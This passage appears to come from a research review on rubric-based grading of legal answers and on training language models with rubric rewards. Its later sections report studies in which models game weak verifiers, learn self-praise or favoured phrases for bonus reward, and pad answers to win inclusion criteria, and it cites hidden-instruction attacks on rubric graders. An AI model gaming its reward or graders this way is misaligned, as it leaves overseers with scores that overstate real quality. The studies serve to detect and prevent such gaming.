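Criteria like these rarely separated the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared the lawyers' scores on individual positive criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent answers scored higher than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and lower in 10.5%. On a rubric with 13 such criteria, an excellent answer would on average do better on about 1.8, worse on 1.4 and equally well on the rest. Differences in strictness between lawyers could easily hide such a small lead.

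A likely cause of the ties is that the model saw the same ten passages from the reference documents at every level. If those passages included the termination fee, an intermediate answer probably mentioned it too, and if they didn't, even an excellent answer would have missed it. The ties did not come from every answer getting nearly full marks, since the lawyers' total scores were spread across the whole range.

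The rubrics also put most weight on completeness, one of the six qualities in the prompt. Yang and colleagues examined 84 criteria from five rubrics and matched 80% of them to these qualities, mostly to completeness. An answer that took clearer positions or handled ambiguity better might have earned few extra points for doing so.

For GPT-5.4, deductions caused much of the problem:

| Average points from GPT-5.4 | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
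|---|---|---|---|
| Earned | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Deducted | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

Better answers earned more points but also lost more. When Yang and colleagues removed the deductions, the share of tasks on which the judge scored excellent answers above intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83%. Subtracting deductions had hidden a difference that was present in the points the judge awarded. The deductions had much less effect on the lawyers' scores, for which the share rose only from 57% to 63%.

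The deductions may still have been correct. GPT-5.4 had to count every occurrence of a fault, and a longer answer has more room for faults. Harvey deducts points because correcting errors takes a lawyer's time. If the extra faults were real, some of the "excellent" answers may not have been better for the person using them. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the deductions were justified.

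### Was length a bias or part of the quality?

Excellent answers were typically 38% longer than good ones and about twice as long as intermediate ones. To see how much length affected the lawyers' judgments, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of them to judge altered versions of pairs they had already seen. The excellent answer stayed the same. The model rewrote the other at its original quality setting, but made it longer than the excellent answer by as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the other had 1,000, the rewritten answer would have about 3,000.

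Over 300 such judgments, the share favouring the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part associated with length, $L$, and a remainder, $Q$:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

Solving these gives $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$ percentage points, so length accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage above chance. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 44% to 94%.

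With length balanced, this model implies that the lawyers would prefer the excellent answer 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 57% covers only some of the pairs and the researchers didn't adjust the rubric scores for length. But they suggest that direct comparison's lead over rubric scoring would be much smaller among answers of equal length.

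The 66% estimates length bias accurately only if the rewriting changed nothing but length. A model that has to write three times as many words will probably add some useful analysis, so lawyers who switched to the longer answer may have been right, in which case the estimate is too high. If the extra words were padding that made the answer worse, and lawyers preferred it anyway, the estimate is too low.

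Length was partly a result of the construction, because two of the six qualities, completeness and analytical depth, take more words. But the same prompt told the model to be concise, and Harvey's rubrics penalise answers of the wrong length. The original comparisons also hint at bias. If longer answers won because of their extra content, they should have won more often when they had much more of it. Their win rate was 64% for the smallest length gaps and 66% for the largest, with no clear trend as the gap grew. The lawyers seem to have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was.

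Length was therefore probably both a bias and a sign of quality, but this experiment can't show how much of each. Some bias would be unsurprising, since irrelevant style easily sways comparisons. A cleaner test would have the model write all three levels at the same word count, then judge them again by both methods.

### What the rubrics and quality levels leave untested

Some lawyers in the study compared two answers and gave an overall verdict, while others checked one answer against a rubric. None gave each answer a single overall mark or compared two answers on precision alone, so we can't tell whether it helped to see both answers or to judge them as a whole. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites a study of American law exams in which a judge that used the rubric to compare answers did as well as one that used it to grade each answer separately. The review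 adds that nobody has tested comparisons that give a reason for each criterion.

Harvey's rubrics are also very different from two broad scales for rigour and usefulness, so the weak results for long checklists don't show that broad scales would do badly. To rate a memo's rigour, a lawyer has to weigh all of its reasoning, while checking for a termination fee only requires finding a number.

The construction also suited overall verdicts, because all six qualities varied together. An excellent answer was meant to be better on all six, so it should win whatever weights a lawyer uses. The main experiment has no pairs with opposite strengths, like reports A and B, which would have no intended order until someone chose the weights.

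Yang and colleagues also tested answers with mixed profiles, which could be excellent on some qualities and intermediate on others. They scored intermediate, good and excellent as 1, 2 and 3, and had the model write answers whose settings for the six qualities averaged either 1.5 or 2.5. GPT-5.4 judged 1,500 pairs and favoured the answer with the higher average 58% of the time by comparison and 45% by rubric, a gap about as large as before. This makes it less likely that comparison's advantage depends on all the qualities changing together, but one answer in each pair still had a clear lead on average. The test also used only one model judge and treated the six qualities as equally important.

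### Tacit judgment and scores that others can check

The argument for overall comparison is that experienced lawyers can recognise good work without being able to list in advance what makes it good. A memo's strategic sense may depend on how its points fit together, which a checklist would miss. Guha (2026) similarly argues in *LegalBench2* that legal quality is a matter of degree on which experts can reasonably disagree. The benchmark ranks responses by several lawyers' pairwise preferences, and Guha proposes separate leaderboards for individual lawyers, which would at least show where their standards differ.

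Yang and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that people find it easier to tell two things apart than to place one on a scale. Their data fit this at least as well. If tacit expertise were the main cause, the most experienced lawyers should gain most from comparison. Lawyers with 20 or more years' experience gained least, with win rates of 55.7% by comparison and 50.6% by rubric, compared with 74.3% and 55.5% for those with four to seven years. This is weak evidence because the senior group had only seven members. Senior lawyers may also have disagreed with the intended order because they valued something else, such as brevity.

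The six qualities were also fairly easy to put into words. The prompt defined each in a sentence, describing judgment, for example, as how decisively an answer takes positions when the material supports them. Lawyers could have scored answers on those definitions, but nobody asked them to. The experiment shows that Harvey's rubrics mostly missed the differences, but it doesn't rule out a rubric that could capture them. When someone raised this point at the talk, Yang replied that comparing preferences with the best possible rubrics was for future work.

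Better-fitted rubrics can do well. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 136 pairs of feedback on student essays. When the model scored each piece of feedback on yes-or-no items tailored to the essay and added up the results, its choice matched the experts' consensus in 125 pairs (91.9%). When it compared the two pieces directly, it matched in 107 (78.7%). The rubric's lead is almost the same size as direct comparison's lead among the lawyers, but the standard was different. Here, experts' preferences defined the right answer, which might have been expected to favor direct comparison.

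The other argument for rubrics is that people can check them. Because the judge had recorded each item separately, Yang and colleagues could see that deductions were cancelling GPT-5.4's gains. A developer who disagrees with the deductions can leave them out of the total. By contrast, the researchers had to bring lawyers back and generate new answers to find out how much length had affected the preferences. Rubrics can still be exploited, however. *SoK* reports that attacks using instructions hidden in an answer succeeded against rubric-based graders 56.9% of the time.

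Written reasons make comparisons easier to check. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (de la Roche, 2025) describes how lawyers at Harvey pick the better of two outputs and explain why. Researchers then sort the explanations into four main categories: alignment, trust, presentation and intelligence. Sorting them can reveal strengths that a win rate doesn't show. For example, Deep Research models, which write long reports, often lose overall but do well on intelligence.

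The reasons people give may not be what swayed them, though. According to de la Roche, those models do well on intelligence because their answers are exceptionally detailed and long. A lawyer impressed by length alone could sincerely describe an answer as more thorough, and the researchers could not tell from the explanation that length was the reason.

Yang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by using a rubric to guide a comparison instead of to produce a score. Lawyers could compare two memos on each of the six qualities and then give an overall verdict. They would still see both memos together, and their answers would record which qualities decided the result. Including a group that gave only the overall verdict would show whether the extra questions had changed it.

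## Training models against rubric scores

Rubrics have become a popular source of rewards for training models on tasks with no single right answer, such as explaining a medical or scientific question. If the judge scores an answer too generously during training, the error can affect more than that one answer, because the model can learn to repeat whatever earned the score. It therefore matters how easily a model can raise its rubric score without improving.

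### From verdicts to a reward

A verifier is a judge that decides whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn those yes-or-no verdicts into a single reward with a weighted sum:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k| (1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so an answer earns their points by avoiding the faults. Suppose a rubric for research reports has a weight of 3 for describing the control condition, 2 for stating the sample size and −1 for overstating the results. A report that describes the control condition, omits the sample size and doesn't overstate the results scores (3 + 0 + 1)/6, or about 0.67.

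The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. So even though the verifier scores each answer alone, training depends only on differences between answers. A verifier that is equally generous to every answer does no harm, but one that is generous only to confident answers teaches the model to sound confident.

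### Gaming the verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. The model went through the prompts five times and wrote 16 answers to each prompt every time, or about a million answers in a medical run.

Each subject had two training runs that differed only in the verifier. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded some of the same answers against the same rubrics but never supplied a reward. On answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier matched it on 92% of the criteria in each subject.

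Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel isn't ground truth. They compared all the judges with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. The strong verifier agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, scoring 80 to their 79 to 81. The weak verifier scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, only four to six points below the panel members.

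That modest difference had large effects in training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the model on 300 prompts and looked at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the verifier accepted now but had rejected 25 steps earlier. They defined

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}.$$

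| Subject | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak medical run, about two-thirds of the model's apparent new successes were ones that no panel member accepted. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise of about 25 points.

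The rate could rise even if the model found no new ways to exploit the verifier. Genuine improvements become rarer as training goes on, so a constant number of verifier errors makes up a larger share of the apparent improvements. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, whose rubrics come from doctors, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain but was still better than before training. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and had hardly fallen by step 450. The weak verifier therefore did more to prevent later improvement than to undo earlier gains.

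A developer watching only the weak verifier's reward wouldn't have known to stop, because that reward kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the trained model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculate the log-probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. Subtracting the first from the second gives a measure that rises toward zero as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. This measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward and peaked within 100 steps of it in every run. But because the method uses answers written to the rubric as its target, it can't reveal anything the rubric omits.

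### Three ways a verifier goes wrong

GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of 53,447 errors, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. These examples are invented:

1. The verifier accepts part of a requirement. A criterion asks a report to describe its control condition and explain why it was chosen, and the verifier gives full credit for the description alone. This kind made up 36% of the errors.
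2. The verifier treats something implied as if the answer had stated it. A criterion requires a warning that the sample is small, and the verifier gives credit because the report mentions having 12 participants (35%).
3. The verifier accepts something close to what the criterion requires. It asks for the median waiting time, and the report gives the mean (29%).

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same, so a better verifier seems to make fewer of the same mistakes. The first kind is also partly a wording problem, since a developer can split a criterion with two requirements into two.

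### Adding a known bias to the reward

A real verifier may have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a training environment called CHERRL, in which they add one known bias at a time:

$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + \alpha b.$$

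The bonus $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. This bonus works like the one for polish in the worked example, except that the model can now learn to earn it. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which is large because they counted an answer as successful if its rubric score was above 0.5.

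They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two sets of tasks, one about following instructions and the other about health. Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs, where the total reward kept climbing while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The table gives the step at which gaming began. The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers.

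| Tasks | Feature | Odds ratio | Gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | step 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |

On both sets of tasks, the model found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality makes such a feature more common at first, which gives the model more chances to collect the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish this, but the order stayed the same in the runs they repeated with bonuses of 0.3 and 1. If this pattern holds more widely, models will first find biases toward features that look like signs of quality, such as headings or a confident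 tone. Those biases are also hard for developers to notice.

The self-praise runs did the most damage, and on two tests they left the model worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bias and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. On an instruction-following test, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7.

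### What the rubric leaves out

A model can also game a rubric that the verifier applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues test this in the second half of their paper, using the medical model trained by the strong verifier. The three panel models compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts, once with the prompt-specific rubrics and once without them. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them. Both methods produced a majority-vote winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

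The judges working without the rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five general qualities and overall:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and the rubrics help explain why. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria. Those that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that the model being trained satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Writing more is a good strategy when nearly every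 point is for including something, and it's much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could become misleading or bloated.

The strong verifier reduced the problem but did not solve it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that the evidence for the explanation is still only correlational, because they didn't retrain the model with more weight on avoiding faults.

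The lower score for factual correctness may also partly reflect the length of the answers. The judges scored by number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two wrong claims and a 3 for three or four. A longer answer makes more claims, so it can score lower even if the same proportion are true. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training, higher scores on the criteria for including content correlated with more incorrect claims (0.20) but not with a higher share of incorrect claims (−0.01). The trained model may have been no less accurate per sentence, although its readers would still have seen more false statements.

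### Why an overall judgment helps, and where it fails

A rubric score reflects only the written criteria, while a judge giving an overall verdict can also penalize padding or misleading emphasis that no criterion mentions. If the rubric score rises while overall verdicts get worse, and a strong verifier has applied the rubric correctly, a missing criterion is a likely cause. Comparing the two is therefore useful even for a developer who trusts the rubric scores.

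However, the judges in this experiment rated completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety before giving an overall preference. Their prompt also told them to score an answer that lists many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter one that is fully accurate. This comes close to describing the two models they were comparing. In effect, the judges used a second, broader rubric. The result is therefore good evidence for checking a rubric against a different standard, but weaker evidence that simply asking "which is better?" would have found the problem. Judges often prefer longer answers, so without those instructions some might have sided with the trained model.

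Overall verdicts can also miss damage that a more specific test finds. Wang and colleagues ran their models on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers. The model that had learned self-praise on the instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the model trained without a bias, although it was far worse at following instructions. They suspect that the judge liked the habits the model had picked up. Developers can use disagreements between a rubric and an overall verdict to choose which answers to read, but experts may still have to decide whether the rubric or the verdict was right.

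Judges with and without rubrics also disagreed less about the trained medical model when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the analysis on HealthBench prompts. Judges using HealthBench's rubrics preferred the trained model in 68% of the cases with clear winners, while judges without them preferred the original in 57%. Criteria about avoiding faults carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench, which may be partly why the disagreement was smaller. But the answers also lengthened less on these prompts, so the rubrics weren't the only difference.

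A developer can look for missing criteria before training starts. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name gives this answer full marks. The paper's system has one model write answers that satisfy every criterion but contain a serious defect. If a separate quality judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer approves the change. It repeats this process for up to seven rounds.

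On nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences, the revised rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The system can't repair an omission that the quality judge also misses. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, cites a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria entirely fails to capture some true standard of quality. That standard may not be one anybody cares about, but the proof means that no such rubric is safe for every purpose.

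### Sums, minimums and thresholds

Even a complete rubric can steer training badly, because the rule for combining its scores determines which improvements are worth making. Suppose a model writes reports that score 5 for rigour and 5 for usefulness, and it has 3 units of effort to improve them. Raising rigour by one point takes 3 units, and raising usefulness by one point takes 1. Effort here represents how hard an improvement is for the model to learn.

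If the reward is the sum of the two scores, the model should spend everything on usefulness. That takes the reports to (5, 8), for a total of 13, while spending everything on rigour would give (6, 5), for a total of only 11. A weight on rigour may not help much. One unit of effort adds $w/3$ to the weighted sum if the model spends it on rigour and $1 - w$ if it spends it on usefulness, so rigour is worth improving only if

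$$\frac{w}{3} > 1 - w, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w > 0.75.$$

A developer who considers rigour twice as important as usefulness, and so gives it a weight of 2/3, would still get a model that improves only usefulness. When the weight on rigour is above 0.75, the model improves only rigour.

If the reward is the lower of the two scores, raising only one does not increase the reward. Raising both by $x$ points uses $3x + x$ of the budget, so a budget of 3 raises each of the reports' scores by 0.75, to 5.75. The total is 11.5, lower than under the sum rule. Compared with that rule, the developer gives up 2.25 points of usefulness for 0.75 points of rigour, which is worthwhile only if careless methods would make the findings unreliable.

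A threshold is a third option. The model could receive the usefulness score as its reward, but only if rigour reaches a set level.

| Aggregation rule | Rigour | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 8 |
| Weighted sum, more than 0.75 on rigour | 6 | 5 |
| Lower of the two scores | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| Usefulness, if rigour is at least 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Usefulness, if rigour is at least 6.5 | no reward within budget | no reward within budget |

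The last row shows the main danger of a threshold, which is setting it too high. Reaching 6.5 would take 4.5 units, so every report gets zero. When all the answers in a group have the same reward, GRPO has no differences to learn from, and the model makes no progress towards the level the developer wanted. A threshold of 5 is too low, because the reports already meet it and the result is the same as for the sum.

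These calculations assume correct scores. An error in the lower score can change the minimum more than it changes the average. For a report at (5, 8), overrating rigour by one point raises the average by half a point but the minimum by a full point. If rigour is both the lower score and the harder one to judge, the reward depends entirely on the less reliable score. A model could then gain more from appearing rigorous than it would under an average.

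Random errors also push a minimum down. If both true scores are 5.75 and each has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, the lower observed score is on average

$$5.75 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 5.19,$$

because the minimum picks whichever score happened to come out lower. With a threshold, errors matter most near the cut-off. A report with a true rigour of 5.6 would miss a threshold of 5.5 about 46% of the time with the same random error, and would lose its whole reward each time.

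### When one criterion depends on another

Some criteria make sense only if an answer meets others first. For example, a report shouldn't get much credit for explaining what its main result means for practitioners if the result is wrong. Simply adding the scores gives that credit anyway. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this false credit propagation in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. It differs from the problem of criteria whose scores rise and fall together, because one criterion determines whether another should count at all.

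Their method, GEAR, has a model mark in advance which criteria in a rubric depend on which. It then discounts a criterion's score according to how likely it is that the answer meets the criteria it depends on. With $p_i$ as the verifier's score for criterion $i$, the adjusted score is

$$q_i = p_i \prod_j \left(q_j + (1 - q_j)\lambda_{ji}\right),$$

where $j$ runs over the criteria that $i$ depends on. The number $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if criterion $j$ fails. Lv and colleagues set it at 0.6 for weak dependencies, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 where the second criterion doesn't apply at all without the first. Suppose the verifier gives 0.9 for the explanation to practitioners but only 0.3 for the correctness of the result, and the dependency is strong. The multiplier is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$, so the explanation counts for about 0.4. A plain sum would count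 the full 0.9, and a strict rule, called hard gating, would count nothing.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each rule, using three runs per rule, and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Aggregation rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than ignoring the dependencies. Lv and colleagues think this is because verifiers make mistakes, and one wrong verdict on a basic criterion cancels valid credit for everything that depends on it. A check against human labels fits that explanation. When an answer had met the basic criterion, hard gating kept only 23% of the credit the answer deserved for the dependent criteria, while GEAR kept 65%. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't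 ties.

Clearer wording can achieve part of the same improvement. When Lv and colleagues wrote the conditions into the criteria and kept the plain sum, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Neither method adds criteria that are missing from the rubric.

### Keeping good answers distinguishable

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, do use a strict threshold, but they try to make the scores it applies to more reliable. Their method, RLR³, trains models on image tasks such as reading charts and solving visual problems. Where possible, a language model only extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a number, and a program checks it. A judge model scores the remaining criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1. The extractor doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy it, and neither model sees the image,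 so neither can work out an answer that the response never gave.

The method also keeps small differences from disappearing when it combines the scores. If three answers score 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 on a criterion, a weighted sum treats them as nearly equal. RLR³ stretches each criterion's scores within the group before adding them up. When all the scores are above a passing level, the formula is

$$\tilde{s}_i = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}},$$

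so these three become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A group in which every answer fails stays at or below 0.5, which prevents the best of several bad answers from getting full credit.

The rubric marks some criteria as essential. An answer gets no reward if it scores below 0.5 on any of these, or between 0.5 and 1 on two or more, so extra detail can't make up for a basic failure. The rule can be harsh because it uses the stretched scores. An answer that scored 0.91 on two essential criteria before stretching would get no reward if other answers in its group had 0.99 on both.

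Yu and colleagues compared RLR³ with training that only checks final answers, using Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and three training datasets. Before training, the model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks. On the three datasets, answer-only training raised the average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, and RLR³ raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. The advantage of RLR³ was small, at 0.8 to 1.7 points, but it appeared on all three datasets. The criteria, the checking and the aggregation all changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the stretched scores or the essential criteria contributed.

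Their audit of the reward model is more informative about gaming. They tested it on ordinary answers and on 1,000 bad ones written to expose its weaknesses. Replacing the program's checks with a model's judgment barely changed accuracy on ordinary answers, from 95.0% to 95.3%. But the share of criteria that wrongly received credit rose from 11.5% to 15.1% for answers that never stated a conclusion, and from 18.0% to 21.2% for deliberate attacks. A developer who tested the two versions only on ordinary answers would have chosen the one that is easier to exploit.

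### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives a model the same target at every step. If opening with a tidy summary satisfies "well organised" on one prompt, it will probably work on every prompt with that criterion. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make such shortcuts less reliable by removing a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, since otherwise an answer could score higher just by getting easier ones. They always test with the full rubric.

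On average, this leaves the ranking of answers unchanged before GRPO rescales the rewards, but it adds noise. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the variance of an answer's lead over its group is

$$f(1 - f) \sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2,$$

where $\delta_k$ is the answer's lead on criterion $k$. Suppose two answers each lead by 5 points and $f = 0.5$. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, the variance is 6.25. If it comes from five criteria worth a point each, the variance is 1.25. An answer that is better in many ways therefore gives a steadier signal than one that exploits a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

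They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, graded the models' answers to new questions. Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest model's medical answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. The table gives Claude's average scores late in training (steps 400 to 600).

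| Model size | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion | 23.2% | 26.2% | 41.6% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 16.3% | 34.4% | 37.8% |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline and did little to raise peak scores. With half the criteria dropped, the largest model's peak score was 31.5% in medicine and 69.8% in science, compared with 31.2% and 67.5% without dropout. A developer who could stop each run at its peak would gain little from dropout, but finding the peak requires regular checks by a better judge.

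The medical gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. Most results come from a single run, but Yang and colleagues trained the medium-sized medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. The first run scored 26.2%, but the second scored 23.1%, no better than the 23.2% without dropout. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing.

The largest medical model did slightly worse with 60% of the criteria dropped than with the full rubric, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. A method that instead gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most scored 27.0%, the lowest of all the medical runs at that size. It may have concentrated the reward on the criteria that the model was learning to game.

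Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because one can keep rewarding a shortcut after the other is dropped. If each of two duplicates has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which raises that figure to 50%. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and model size, though the 2.8 comes from comparing it with the weaker of the two repeated medical runs. Neither version can make up for an incomplete rubric. If no criterion penalises padding, a model can pad its answers without losing points.
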